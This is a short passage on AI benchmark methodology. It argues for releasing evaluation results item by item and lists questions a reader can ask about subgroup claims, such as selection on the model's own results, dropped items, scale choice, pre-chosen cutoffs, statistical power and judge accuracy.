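Publishing the underlying results would let readers check them. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for releasing results item by item, and uses such data to examine the quality of benchmark items. For yes-or-no scores, readers can redo a baseline split with held-out trials if they have the numbers of successes and trials for each item in each condition. They also need the individual responses to try another judge or look for faults that affected several trials at once.

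A reader who has only the published paper can still ask a few questions about a subgroup claim:

- Did the tested model's own results decide which group each item was in? If so, did the evaluators measure the baseline with different trials?
- Did they drop any items because of what happened under the intervention?
- How far could each group's score have moved in each direction?
- Would the difference keep its sign in log-odds, or as a share of the headroom?
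- Did the evaluators choose the groups and cutoffs before seeing the effects, and how many other comparisons did they try?
- How many items are in the smallest group, and how large a difference could the study have detected?
- Is the judge equally accurate in both groups and both conditions?
- What was the effect on all items together?
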